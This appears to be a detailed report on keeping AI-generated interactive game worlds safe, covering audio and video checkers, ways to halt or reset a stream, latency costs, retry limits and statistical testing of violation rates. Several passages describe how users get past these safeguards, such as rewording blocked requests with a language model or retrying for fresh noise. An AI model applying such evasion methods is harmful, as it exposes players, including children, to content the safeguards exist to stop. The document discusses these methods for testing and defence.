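Most interactive world models are still silent. *EchoWM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, only one of which reportedly produces sound. The paper's own model generates environmental sound, music and speech along with the picture, and Genie 4 also has sound. *MaineCoon* (2026) describes a model that produces synchronised sound and video chunk by chunk, at up to 47.5 frames a second on one data-centre card, so a scream can reach the player as quickly as a picture can.

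Speech that begins as text is still the easiest case. *SentGuard* (2026) checks a language model's reply sentence by sentence while the model is still writing. It caught 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false alarm rate of 7.41%. If that rate applied to each reply, a character who spoke ten times would be wrongly cut off at least once in about half of all conversations. *Ottilie* (2026) describes a virtual host for live shopping streams that reads chat aloud. On the first night, several viewers tried to exploit this by typing strings that mean nothing in writing but sound profane. The host's output filter covers everything the audience might hear, including viewers' names and the host's stock replies.

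When the model generates sound directly, there is no script to read. Kang, Fang and Li (2026), in *AudioGuard*, run two checks side by side. One detector listens for sounds such as gunfire, screams and sexual noises, and for features of the voice, such as whether the speaker is a child. A second system transcribes any speech and classifies the text. Simple rules combine the results. For example, a rule might block a clip if

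$$s_{\text{child}} \ge \tau_1 \quad \text{and} \quad c_{\text{sexual}} \ge \tau_2$$

where $s_{\text{child}}$ is the score for a child's voice, $c_{\text{sexual}}$ is the score for sexual language, and the two thresholds are the operator's choice. This suits age settings well, since a game can permit gunfire at 16 and restrict it at 7 without retraining the detector.

AudioGuard correctly judged 87.6% of clips without speech and 83.2% of clips in a speech test, compared with 74.9% and 35.7% for Gemini 3. But it took 1.42 seconds per clip, nearly twice the playing time of a Self-Forcing chunk. An operator that held the sound back for that long would also have to delay the picture to keep lips and footsteps in sync. Each chunk lasts three quarters of a second, long enough for about two words, so the checker would need to keep the preceding seconds of audio and reread the transcript as each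 new chunk arrived.

The hardest cases involve sound and picture together. A scream behind a closed door may turn a harmless corridor into a torture scene. PEGI accepts realistic fighting at 12 only if there is no obvious pain, but a guard can cry out in pain while the picture shows none. Current AI judges handle such combinations badly. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges assessed generated videos with sound, and all three agreed on only 62% of the results. People who inspected the outputs found that the judges had missed harm that came from the combination of sound and picture.

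No one seems to have published a test of a sound checker inside a live generated world. The figures above come from separate clips, typed replies and finished videos, so an operator can't use them to work out how many seconds of harmful sound a player would hear before the system reacted. An operator could measure this in its own game by applying the exposure formula to harmful seconds of audio instead of harmful frames, and having people label the sound and picture together.

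## What to do when a violation is caught

When the verifier finds harm in a chunk, the operator can keep that chunk off the screen, but the game still has to show something next. The generator has also stored the chunk in its cached state, so it tends to draw later chunks to match. An operator can respond in five main ways:

| Response | What the player sees | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
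| End the session | The picture stops and a message appears | The player loses the world, even after a false alarm | The player starts the same world again |
| Freeze or blur | The last approved frame, or a blurred scene | The player can't act, and the verifier has to read every chunk until the scene is clear | The harm is still there when the picture returns |
| Return to an earlier state | A jump back in time | Memory for saved copies of the cache | The generator draws the harm again |
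| Replace the text and continue | The scene changes gradually | Little extra computation | The generator ignores the new text |
| Cut to a prepared scene | A sudden change of place | Somebody has to make and test the scene, and the player loses progress | The old scene comes back if part of the cache survives |

Freezing works best as a stopgap before one of the other responses, because it gives the system time to check a chunk or load a new world. Blurring suits mild or doubtful content. A blurred fight is still recognisable, and its sound reveals more, so the operator should mute the audio too. Content that the operator bans for all ages should never appear, even blurred.

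### Trying to repair the stream

Most players would prefer a game that removes the harm and continues. Cao and colleagues built such a system and found that it worked badly. When the scorer flagged a chunk, the system withheld it, restored the cached state from one chunk earlier and generated the chunk again from the same noise. The team tested three versions of this method. The first replaced the original text with a harmless one, the second pushed the generator's hidden states away from harmful content, and the third did both and also rebuilt the last two chunks of the cache under the new text.

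| Response to an alarm | Harmful frames seen |
|---|---|
| None | 46.25 |
| Push the hidden states | 40.74 |
| Replace the text | 36.51 |
| Do both and rebuild recent cache | 36.03 |
| Have the verifier check each regenerated chunk | 25.09 |
| Stop the stream | 6.09 |

Pushing the hidden states lowered the score but left most of the harmful content on screen. Over 359 interventions, the average score of the regenerated chunk fell from 9.26 to −5.21, and the alarm cleared in 88.3% of cases. The team had calculated the direction of the push from the same hidden states that the scorer uses, so the push changed the score more than the picture. An operator should therefore judge any repair by the decoded frames.

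The experiment used open requests for harm, and the system went back only one chunk. A game might do better by returning to a copy from ten seconds earlier and using fresh noise, especially if the harm was accidental, but the team didn't test this. In a game with an engine, the operator would also have to restore the world state from the same moment. Otherwise the picture might show a guard standing while the engine still has him kneeling.

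### Why a new instruction may not work

Replacing the text prompt often fails, even for harmless changes. In *Residual Guidance for Real-Time Interactive Video Generation*, Park, Moon and colleagues (2026) changed the prompt halfway through 100 ten-second videos, for example to turn a white bear black. On Self-Forcing, 80% of the changes did not appear in the remaining five seconds. On LongLive, which rebuilds its cache when the prompt changes, 64% did not appear.

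To find the cause, the team measured how much the model's prediction moved when the text changed, with and without the cache:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \hat{x}(C, y_{\text{new}}) - \hat{x}(C, y_{\text{old}}) \rVert}{\lVert \hat{x}(\varnothing, y_{\text{new}}) - \hat{x}(\varnothing, y_{\text{old}}) \rVert}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the predicted clean chunk, $C$ is the cache, $\varnothing$ is an empty cache, and $y_{\text{old}}$ and $y_{\text{new}}$ are the two texts. If $\rho$ were 1, the cache wouldn't weaken the new text's effect at all. In the first denoising pass, which largely settles what a chunk will contain, $\rho$ was 0.18 for Self-Forcing and 0.27 for LongLive. With only the previous chunk in the cache, it rose only to 0.28 and 0.42. The cached pictures therefore weakened the new text's effect, and the previous chunk alone was enough to cause most of the reduction.

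Park and colleagues' remedy, residual guidance, doesn't change the cache. It adds noise to the previous chunk, denoises it once under the new text with an empty cache, and uses the difference between the result and the original chunk to correct the first two denoising passes of the next chunk. Across seven streaming systems, the share of single-attribute changes that succeeded rose from 21% to 58%, and generation slowed by 6%. That would help a player who wants a black bear, but about four changes in ten still failed, so the method isn't reliable enough to remove a violation. The tests also didn't include harmful scenes.

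### What a reset has to discard

A reset works only if it removes the old pictures. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Old Scene Lives in the Cache*, studied this on LongLive, whose cache holds the latest six latent frames of a stream and permanently keeps the first three so that the video stays consistent. They changed the setting of 32 videos, for example from a city street to an aquarium, and counted a video as clear if three named objects from the old scene were gone 6.7 seconds later. In the 20 videos that showed people, they also measured how closely the person's face matched the original.

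| What happens to the cache | Videos cleared, out of 32 | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all of it | 0 | 0.73 |
| Keep the first frames and only the latest one | 0 | 0.73 |
| Recompute the first frames under the new text | 0 | 0.73 |
| Replace the first frames | 3 | 0.40 |
| Replace the recent frames | 20 | 0.36 |
| Replace both | 31 | 0.35 |

Waiting for the old frames to leave the cache doesn't help. The six recent latent frames cover only about 1.5 seconds and had all been replaced well before the 6.7-second check, but by then the generator had copied the street into new frames.

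Rebuilding the cache from the existing frames and the new text, as *LongLive* proposes, also cleared none of the 32 videos. According to *LongLive*, discarding the whole cache makes the picture jump. That would be a defect in a film, but it is acceptable after a violation.

Other systems store the past in more places. *DiT as Real-Time Rerenderer* (2026) describes a video-editing system that keeps a reference image permanently at the front of its cache. When the style changes, it also keeps the most recent frame for a smooth transition, which is exactly the frame that a safety reset needs to remove. Depending on the design, an operator may have to clear:

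- recent frames and the permanently stored first frames
- reference images and any older frames that the system can retrieve
- stored 3D views of places the player has visited
- the current text, earlier edits and the planner's notes
- recent sound, if the model uses it to generate more

Clearing the pictures won't be enough if a planning model guides events and its plan for the next scene still includes an execution. According to 虎嗅网's *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？* (2026), Genie 4 uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to plan and guide events while the simulation runs.

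The replacement text should describe only what the player should see. Zhou and colleagues found that objects named in negative sentences could reappear even after a hard cut, so "a clean hall" is safer than "a hall with no blood".

A full reset also changes the player's character. Zhou and colleagues' method, Molt Forcing, builds the new scene from an empty cache but keeps the parts of the old frames that show the main character. It cleared 30 of the 32 videos, with a face similarity of 0.59. An operator could use it when the harm is in the background, but if there is blood on the character's tunic, the method might carry it into the new scene.

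The safest way to continue is probably to cut to a short clip made from authored assets, such as a door closing, while the generator starts a new world from an empty cache. The operator can test that starting world many times in advance. It should be quite different from the scene that caused the violation, because a player who returns to the same boxing gym may soon see blood again. The verifier should also check every chunk for the first several seconds of the new world.

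### How long the player has to wait

Before the system can respond, it has to wait for the verifier. Cao and colleagues' verifier takes 322 milliseconds per chunk. Their cascade called it on an average of 0.44 of the seven chunks in a harmless stream, so the average wait was

$$0.44 \times 0.322 \approx 0.14 \text{ seconds}$$

for about five seconds of video. Over ten minutes, this adds up to about 52 pauses and 17 seconds of waiting. A fixed buffer of 322 milliseconds would avoid the pauses but delay the response to every key press. In Matrix-Game 4.0, for example, it would raise the delay from 112 milliseconds to 434.

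That delay is too long for a shooter. *Am I Playing Better Now?* (Riahi and Watson, 2021) cites research in which players of such games noticed a delay of 100 milliseconds and found 200 annoying. *Comparing the Effects of Network Latency versus Local Latency* (Liu, Claypool and colleagues, 2021) tested experienced players of *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. Adding 100 milliseconds of local latency, the delay between the player's hand and the screen, lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, from an average of about 18%, and lowered players' ratings of the experience by 1.6 points on a five-point scale. The same delay on the network did less than half as much harm. A buffer on the picture resembles local latency, because nothing on the screen responds until the delay has passed.

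Slower games allow more delay. The same paper cites a study in which casual *Minecraft* players were insensitive to network delays of up to a second. A generated world for sightseeing could probably use the fixed buffer, though players may tolerate less delay when it affects the whole picture.

It is harder to say how players would react to occasional pauses. *Small Latency Variations Do Not Affect Player Performance in First-Person Shooters* (Schmid, Halbhuber et al., 2023) found no harm to the performance of 28 players when the delay varied by up to 50 milliseconds either way. But the paper also describes a driving experiment in which people kept to their lane less well when the delay varied between 400 and 1,100 milliseconds than when it was a constant 700. A pause of 322 milliseconds lies between these cases. In a fantasy adventure, the scorer would also probably call the verifier most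 often during fights, when a pause does the most damage.

A game for adults could show the doubtful chunk while the verifier checks it. At 16 frames a second, the player would see about five frames before the system could stop the stream. Under the example 12 setting, that would count as an incident, even though five frames is well within the 24-frame exposure limit.

### Players who try again

After a stream is stopped, the player can submit the same request again. Cao and colleagues simulated someone who submits a harmful request up to four times and keeps whichever stream isn't stopped. The generator starts from different noise each time, so one attempt may get through where another failed. With the cascade, total exposure rose from 2.53 frames for a single attempt to 8.28 frames (about half a second) for the whole series. With the verifier running on every chunk, it rose from 0.91 to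 2.34 frames.

The simulated player eventually got an uninterrupted stream for 34% of the requests. Some of these streams were harmless, since about 22% of the requests produced no harmful frames even without a safeguard. The requests that got through took 1.58 attempts on average, so a limit of two attempts would have stopped at most 29% of them. Limits are more useful against someone who would otherwise try 50 times.

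After a stop, the operator may achieve more by running the verifier on every chunk for the rest of that account's day. This should bring total exposure closer to 2.34 frames. Few accounts would need this at once, and an honest player would notice little beyond some extra delay.

The operator could also reuse the same noise when an account resubmits the same request, so that the retry gives nearly the same result. A player could get around this by changing a word or moving differently, but the prompt filter would at least check the new wording. In Project Genie, Google instead offers to start a new world from the same prompts when a session ends. That is convenient after a normal session, but a game should remove the option after a violation.

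### When the player did nothing wrong

An operator should have stronger evidence than a stopped stream before penalizing an account. It should follow Roblox in not punishing players for the model's mistakes. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, about 24% of harmless requests on risky subjects, such as boxing, led to harmful video. Suppose that 900 players each make three such requests and the results are independent. About 12 of them would get harmful video all three times, and a rule that suspended players after three stops would punish them even though their requests were harmless.

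The operator should record refused requests separately from stopped scenes. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes how Gemini's text models report a blocked prompt differently from a blocked response. A game could count only refused requests toward a penalty, and only if the player continues after a clear warning. A person should review the record before the operator suspends anyone. However, a request for sexual images of children justifies immediate suspension and review, though such an image does not if the model produced it without being asked.

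The message after a stop should make clear who was at fault. If the model caused the violation, telling a boxing fan "The game drew something it shouldn't have" is fairer than warning them about breaking the rules. The operator could also return any playing time or credits the player lost.

### Short sessions

Project Genie launched with a limit of 60 seconds a session. In TechCrunch's *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator* (2026), the reason Google's Shlomi Fruchter gave was computing cost, not safety. Each session has a chip dedicated to it, he said, so shorter sessions let Google serve more people.

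The limit still has some safety value because it ends the harm within a minute if every check fails, and nothing carries over if the next session starts with an empty cache. But 60 seconds is 40 times the longest exposure that the example 12 setting allows for one incident. Short sessions also don't make each minute of play safer. In Cao and colleagues' harmful streams, about 57% of the frames were harmful in the five-second test and 54% in the 15-second test, although the two tests used somewhat different settings.

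Frequent restarts also help people who want to get around the safeguards. Someone who plays one-minute sessions for an hour gets up to 60 new worlds, each with new random noise. An operator that relies on short sessions should count each player's attempts across all their sessions.

### Reports and stored evidence

Players will see some violations that the checks miss. In Project Genie, they can report one by opening the project, finding the clip, choosing "Flag output" and selecting what was wrong. Legal problems have a separate form. Reporting afterward suits a one-minute session, but in a longer game, the player should be able to press a button at the moment of the violation. The button could also hide the picture immediately, which protects the player before anyone reads the report.

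The operator needs to know what the player saw. It can keep the last 30 seconds of play in temporary memory and save them only after a report or an alarm. The operator should also save a sample of false alarms to find out how often the checker interrupts harmless play.

An operator could in principle save only the random seed, the text, the player's inputs and the model version, which take up kilobytes, and recreate the video when an investigator needs it. Cao and colleagues regenerated all 599 of their test streams months later and got identical scores for every chunk. Recreating the video requires the same model of graphics card, because tiny rounding differences on a different one grow into large ones within two chunks. The operator would also have to keep every old version of the neural model. The operator shouldn't recreate sexual images of children, since that could mean producing illegal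 material again. How to preserve and report such material depends on national law.

Even a small record may contain private material, such as a photograph of the player's home or typed text they wouldn't want anyone to see. Google lets Project Genie users delete their data at any time, and a game operator that offers the same has to decide what happens to evidence of a violation. A reasonable policy would delete ordinary sessions within days, keep reported ones until the case is closed, and limit who can open them. The operator should explain this policy to players before they start.

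Reported clips can also be fake. According to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, all video and audio from the model carries the SynthID watermark. The watermark can help show that a clip came from a Google model, but the operator needs its own record to connect the clip to a particular session.

### Players of different ages in one world

A shared world is harder to moderate because the same scene may be acceptable for one player but not another. The technology for shared worlds is also immature. Google DeepMind lists interactions between users, several independent agents and shared environments as an ongoing research challenge for Genie 4.

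If everyone watches the same stream, the simplest rule is to apply the youngest player's setting. An adult who joins a 12-year-old's game then gets the 12 setting. The operator could also keep age groups apart, but that would prevent a parent from playing with a child.

An engine-based game can also keep one world state in the engine while the video model draws a separate view for each player. The adult could see blood in a sword fight while the child sees none. Events are harder to hide. If the adult kills a guard who has surrendered, the child's game has to show the guard dead, missing or mysteriously unharmed. The rules about what characters can do should therefore follow the youngest player's setting, while details such as blood can follow each player's own.

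The youngest player may also join late. If two adults have spent ten minutes in a bloody battle, switching a shared stream to the 12 setting won't remove the blood from its cache. The operator should start a new scene from an empty cache before the child can see anything. The prompt filter should then check every player's text against the stricter setting.

Stopping the whole game after each violation would let one player ruin it for everyone. Suppose five friends are exploring a castle and one keeps typing requests for torture. The game should refuse the requests and, if they continue, take away that player's ability to type events. If a harmful chunk still appears in only one player's view, the system can stop that view and leave the others running. If all five share a single stream, they all have to move to the prepared scene, but only the player who typed the requests should lose any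 privileges.

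## Testing a world that cannot be played through in advance

A game with a prompt filter, an edited model and a frame checker will still show some violations, and nobody can count them by playing every possible scene. The operator has to play a sample and estimate the rate from that. A test could go like this:

1. Write down what counts as a violation, including the exposure limits and the rules that depend on context.
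2. Draw a sample of opening scenes and player behaviour.
3. Run whole sessions with every safeguard on, using both people and automated players.
4. Record the picture and sound, and have judges mark the violations.
5. Calculate the rate of each kind of violation, with a margin of error.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model, a filter or a setting changes.

An age specification covers most of the first step, but it may leave out physical risks. *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for video models, includes rapid flashing, which can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. A program can detect the flashing by measuring changes in brightness, without an AI judge.

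### Choosing what to play

The sample should resemble actual play. Before launch, the operator can collect openings and edits from trial players, and after launch it can draw them from its logs. The sample should include long sessions with several edits, because Genie 4's picture drifts most in those sessions.

A purely random sample spends most of its time in meadows and quiet streets. The game in the earlier example received 9,000 everyday openings a day and 900 harmless ones on risky subjects, so 1,000 random sessions from these two groups would include only about 90 boxing matches and battlefields. The operator can instead play 500 sessions of each kind and weight the results:

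$$\hat p = \sum_i w_i\,\hat p_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of real sessions that belong to kind $i$, and $\hat p_i$ is the share of test sessions of that kind that had a violation. If one everyday session and 20 risky ones had violations, the raw violation rate would be 2.1%, but the weighted estimate would be 0.55%.

The test also needs requests that the developers haven't used, even in a slightly different form, to adjust the safeguards. Cao and colleagues wrote each unsafe request in two versions, one of which began with an ordinary scene, and put both versions in the same half of their data. If they had split the pairs, their scorer could have done well on the test half just by recognising near-copies of requests in the other half.

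### What a clean test proves

If a test of $n$ independent sessions finds no violations, the true rate could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 3,000 test sessions produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.1%. Within that bound, a service with a million sessions a day could still have up to 1,000 with violations every day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the operator needs about three million clean sessions.

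Three million one-minute sessions add up to 50,000 hours of play. If each graphics card runs one session in real time, 1,000 cards could generate them in 50 hours. Checking every chunk with Cao and colleagues' verifier would take roughly another 21,500 card-hours. A large company could afford this for a major release, but a small studio probably couldn't.

Session length matters as much as the number of sessions. The example 12 setting allows one incident in 1,000 hours, but 3,000 one-minute sessions total only 50 hours. If no incidents occurred in that time, the test would rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates higher than one incident every 17 hours, a limit about 60 times looser than the specification.

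A long test will probably find some incidents, and it can still support the limit if it is long enough:

| Incidents found | Hours of play needed to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 4 | 9,200 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

A game that meets the limit can still fail the shortest test, which requires 3,000 hours without an incident. A game with half the permitted rate of incidents has only a 22% chance of passing. In a 10,000-hour test that allows four incidents, the same game would have a 44% chance, and a game with a fifth of the permitted rate would have a 95% chance. An operator should therefore aim for a rate well below its published limit.

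Severe incidents need a longer test. In the example specification, each one counts as ten ordinary incidents, so the limit is one per 10,000 hours even if no ordinary incidents occur. Supporting that limit takes 30,000 hours of testing without a severe incident.

These calculations assume that sessions are independent, but sessions that begin in the same boxing gym tend to go wrong together. A common correction is

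$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of sessions per opening and $\rho$ measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If an operator plays 100 openings 30 times each and $\rho$ is 0.1, its 3,000 sessions are worth about 770 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.39%. If the opening completely determined the result, the test would be worth only 100 sessions and the bound would be 3%. New openings are therefore more valuable than repeats.

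An operator can also mislead itself by repeating a test until it passes. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000 sessions, a test of 3,000 sessions has a 5% chance of finding no failures, but if the operator runs ten such tests, there is a 40% chance that at least one will find none. The operator should fix the number of sessions in advance and keep the results of every run, including those that failed.

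### People and automated players

About 19 people working full time could play 3,000 hours in a month. For 30,000 hours, an operator needs automated players, which are programs that read the screen and choose what to press or type.

The simplest automated player wanders at random, which shows what the model generates for a player without a plan. An agent with a goal gets further. Google DeepMind's agent SIMA carries out tasks in virtual environments, and the company gives it goals inside Genie 3. The world model receives only the agent's actions, not the goal. Google DeepMind uses this arrangement for research on agents, but an operator could use it to test content, with goals such as crossing the battlefield or getting past the castle guard. The company warns that agents can perform only a limited range of actions and don't necessarily make text edits themselves. In a safety test, a language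 model could write those edits.

Replaying recorded key presses takes fewer resources, but it works badly beyond a few seconds. The original player was reacting to a different picture, so the recording may soon send the character into a wall.

Human testers are still necessary, because they do things that nobody thought to program and notice problems that nobody defined. The operator can also have human testers and automated players start from the same openings and compare how many violations each group runs into per hour. If the human testers' rate is three times as high, the automated rate is too low an estimate.

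### Ordinary players and determined ones

Random play mostly finds common problems. If a violation appears only after three particular edits in the right order, and a player might plausibly type any of 1,000 edits each time, a random player would find it about once in a billion attempts. A player who can see from the picture when an edit has helped can search for one edit at a time, which takes at most 3,000 tries. Others can then copy the edits without searching.

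Cao and colleagues' results show how much the method of testing matters. When the openly harmful requests kept their original wording, the prompt filter let no harmful frames through. After a language model reworded the blocked requests, 19 of the resulting streams (about 5% of the blocked requests) showed at least one harmful frame despite both the filter and the cascade.

The same experiment shows why an operator can't multiply the failure rates of separate safeguards to get the overall rate. If a filter and a frame checker each miss one case in 100, they will together miss one in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. For reworded requests that produced disturbing imagery from the start, the cascade removed none of the harmful frames, and running the verifier on every chunk did little better.

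An operator should report ordinary and adversarial results separately. For ordinary play, it should report the number of incidents per 1,000 hours. For adversarial testing, it should report the share of forbidden scenes that skilled testers reached within a fixed number of attempts, and what the testers knew about the safeguards.

Combining the violation rates for ordinary and hostile sessions would hide an assumption about how many players are hostile. With a million sessions a day, one violation per 100,000 ordinary sessions and a 5% success rate for hostile ones, an operator would see about 10 violations a day from ordinary sessions. Hostile sessions would add 50 a day if they made up one in 1,000 of the total, or 500 if they made up one in 100. A combined rate would also count a violation shown to an ordinary player, who may be a child and never asked for it, the same as one that a hostile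 player produced on purpose while playing alone.

### What benchmarks of short clips measure

Two published benchmarks cover part of this ground. Potter and colleagues sent 780 requests in 13 risk categories to seven text-to-video models. Some requests asked for harm directly, and others looked harmless but had a harmful purpose. An AI judge examined ten frames from each video:

| Generator | Requests it did not refuse | Harmful videos |
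|---|---|---|
| Four open models | 100% | 24–36% |
| Pika | 97% | 40% |
| Luma | 75% | 17% |
| Nova Reel | 37% | 10% |

The open models had no built-in way to refuse, but a commercial model isn't necessarily safer, since Pika produced the most harmful videos of the seven.

Disguised requests led to fewer harmful videos than direct ones on every model except Nova Reel, where the rate rose from 8% to 11%. Potter and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' limited ability to follow disguised requests. A more capable model might therefore produce more harmful videos in response to them.

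The second benchmark is closer to Project Genie, where a world can start from a picture and some text. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 392 starting pictures with text in ten categories. In many of the pairs, the picture and the text are harmless separately but harmful together. An AI judge scored videos from five models, whose average scores ranged from 17.1 for Runway's Gen-3 Turbo to 44.5 for CogVideoX. These scores are not percentages of harmful videos.

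Gen-3 Turbo also had the lowest quality score and CogVideoX the highest, and Ma and colleagues conclude that safety and quality trade off against each other. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because Kling scored better than I2VGen-XL on both measures. But a model can get a good safety score because it failed to draw what the text described, so a safety score should be reported with a quality score.

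Ma and colleagues reported an 80% failure rate across seven of the ten categories for filters that read only the text or only the picture. An operator can use such pairs of text and pictures to test whether its opening check considers both together.

Neither benchmark measures a world that a player can steer. Each request is fixed before generation starts, so nobody can turn the camera, return to an earlier place or add a character. The clips are also short, under ten seconds in VMDT and about five or six seconds for the open models in SafeGen-Bench. The scores don't show how many harmful frames a viewer would see before a safeguard acted. Even in short clips, ten sampled frames could easily miss a rapid flash. Both teams tested older generators, so the results are a poor guide to current ones.

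An operator can't multiply a clip score to get an hourly rate, because the risk changes with the player's choices. For example, ten minutes in a meadow may carry less risk than ten seconds in a field hospital.

Cao and colleagues' streams, in which the text request changes, come closer to a steerable world. Testing with a fixed request can be misleading, since the cascade removed 95% of harmful frames when the request stayed the same but only 39% after it switched to an unsafe one. The test still had only one scripted change, no movement controls and about five seconds of video. A benchmark for games would need openings, scripted edits and automated players that continue for minutes, with separate results for each stage of a session.

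### Testing the judges

People can't watch 50,000 hours of recordings, so software has to do most of the judging, and the operator has to find out how often it is wrong. Potter and colleagues' AI judge agreed with people 86% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also audited their automatic labeller in more detail. Fifty people who weren't among the paper's authors judged 790 chunks, with at least three judgments for each. They saw six frames from each chunk side by side and rated the chunk safe, arguable or harmful, without knowing the request or the automatic label. The sample included every chunk from 70 complete streams, plus 150 chunks that the labeller had flagged and 150 that it had passed. The team weighted the results to represent the whole experiment.

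The people agreed strongly with one another. The labeller's accuracy depended on how the team treated the arguable chunks:

| Arguable chunks count as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96.1% | 82.8% |
| Safe | 81.4% | 87.1% |

Precision is the share of flagged chunks that people considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful chunks that the labeller flagged. With both figures, an operator can correct a measured rate:

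$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

The labeller flagged 38.1% of the chunks in the main experiment. The corrected rate is 44% if arguable chunks count as harmful and 36% if they count as safe. The operator should therefore decide before the test how to count arguable chunks, or report both corrected rates.

The team recalculated exposure for the 70 complete streams using the human judgments. After the harm began, viewers saw 48.6 frames without a safeguard, 3.1 with the cascade and 1.2 with the verifier on every chunk. The safeguards' ranking therefore doesn't depend on the automatic labels. The audit is less informative about harm in motion, because participants saw still frames, and it didn't cover sound.

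Precision measured on mostly harmful requests doesn't carry over to ordinary play. If 1,000 of a million chunks (about 208 hours) were harmful, the labeller, with 82.8% recall, would find 828 of them. It would also flag about 8,900 harmless chunks, based on the 0.89% false-positive rate measured when the team set its thresholds. Precision would fall from 96% to about 9%, and the share of chunks flagged would be nearly ten times the share that were harmful.

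The operator can correct for this if it knows the share of harmless chunks that the judge flags, $a$, and the judge's recall, $r$:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{r-a}$$

where $q$ is the flagged rate and $p$ the true one. For rare violations, though, a tiny error in $a$ ruins the estimate. In this example, using 0.80% for $a$ in place of 0.89% would double the estimated rate of harm, from 0.1% to 0.21%.

Having people review every alarm is safer. At ten seconds each, the 9,700 or so alarms would take about 27 hours. This removes the false alarms but doesn't catch the 172 harmful chunks among the 990,000 that the judge did not flag. Even if a random check of 3,000 unflagged chunks found no violations, the judge could still have missed up to about 990. The operator can estimate recall with less work by mixing known violations into the recordings, although these may be easier to spot than naturally occurring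 ones.

Missed violations also weaken a clean result. If the judge catches 83% of sessions with a violation, 3,000 clean sessions support an upper bound of 0.12% on the share of sessions with a violation, and lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3.6 million clean sessions. The judge should also be a different model from the frame checker. Otherwise, any violation that the model fails to recognise will reach the player and never appear in the test results.

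### Testing again after a change

After any change to the model, the operator should first run the openings that caused trouble before, along with a set of risky ones. This takes hours and may reveal an obvious failure. The operator still needs to run a full test before release, because the change may have created problems in scenes that used to be safe.

Small changes in rare events are hard to detect. If the old model had 10 incidents in 10,000 hours and the new one had 20 in the same time, an increase at least that large would occur by chance about 5% of the time even if the two were equally safe. An operator that can't run a longer test could release the new model to a small share of players first and watch their sessions closely. Each age setting also needs its own result, since a new model can be safer than the old one at the 18 setting but less safe at the 12 setting.

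### What Google has disclosed about Genie

Google DeepMind wrote of Genie 3 that its open-ended and real-time capabilities create new challenges for safety, and that the developers had worked with an internal responsibility team. For Genie 4, the company reports "internal rigorous safety evaluations", an early release to trusted testers, and strict guardrails consistent with the policies for Google's other models.

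These are sensible measures, but the description gives no violation rate, number of test sessions, false alarm rate or adversarial test results. An outsider can't tell from it whether a player is likely to see a violation once in 100 hours or once in 100,000.

Companies often publish such details in a model card, a short document about how they built and tested a model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, in a version whose latest entry is dated 5 November 2026, lists cards for dozens of models, including the video generator Veo 3, but none for Genie. Genie 3 had been open to subscribers since January. Genie 4 opened to them two weeks after the latest entry, so its card may have come later.

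A model card might not show how often a model fails. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an image generator, describes tests for violence, hate and sexual content, separate evaluations by specialist teams, and red-teaming. It reports that Imagen 4 performed "similar to or better than" Imagen 3 in the safety tests run during development. This comparison is useful to a reader who knows how often Imagen 3 failed, but it doesn't include a failure rate for either model.

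A studio that rents Genie 4 should therefore ask Google for figures under contract. It should also test its own game, because Google's evaluations of the general model wouldn't cover the studio's openings, age settings or added filters.

### What an outside assessor should ask for

An outside assessor can't repeat a test of 10,000 hours, but a much smaller one can expose a false claim. If an operator claims one incident in 1,000 hours and the assessor finds two in 100 hours of ordinary play, the chance of seeing that many under the claimed rate is less than 0.5%. A clean 100 hours would prove little. The assessor therefore needs the operator's evidence as well as its own sessions, and should ask for:

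- the written definition of a violation, with examples of borderline decisions, dated before the test
- the exact versions and settings of the model, planner, filters and frame checker, and a list of changes since the test
- how the operator chose openings and player behaviour, and how it weighted them
- the hours played by people and by automated players, for each age setting and session length
- the number of incidents at each level of severity, with upper bounds and the longest exposure, for both picture and sound
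- the share of harmless requests refused and harmless sessions interrupted, including those on risky subjects
- the adversarial results, with the testers' skills, access, time and number of attempts
- the judge's precision and recall on recordings from this game, checked against people
- the results of every test run, including failed and abandoned ones
- records from live play, such as player reports, confirmed violations and the time taken to fix them
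- a random sample of recordings that the assessor selects, subject to privacy and the law on illegal images
- access to the version that players use, so that the assessor can run sessions the operator hasn't seen in advance
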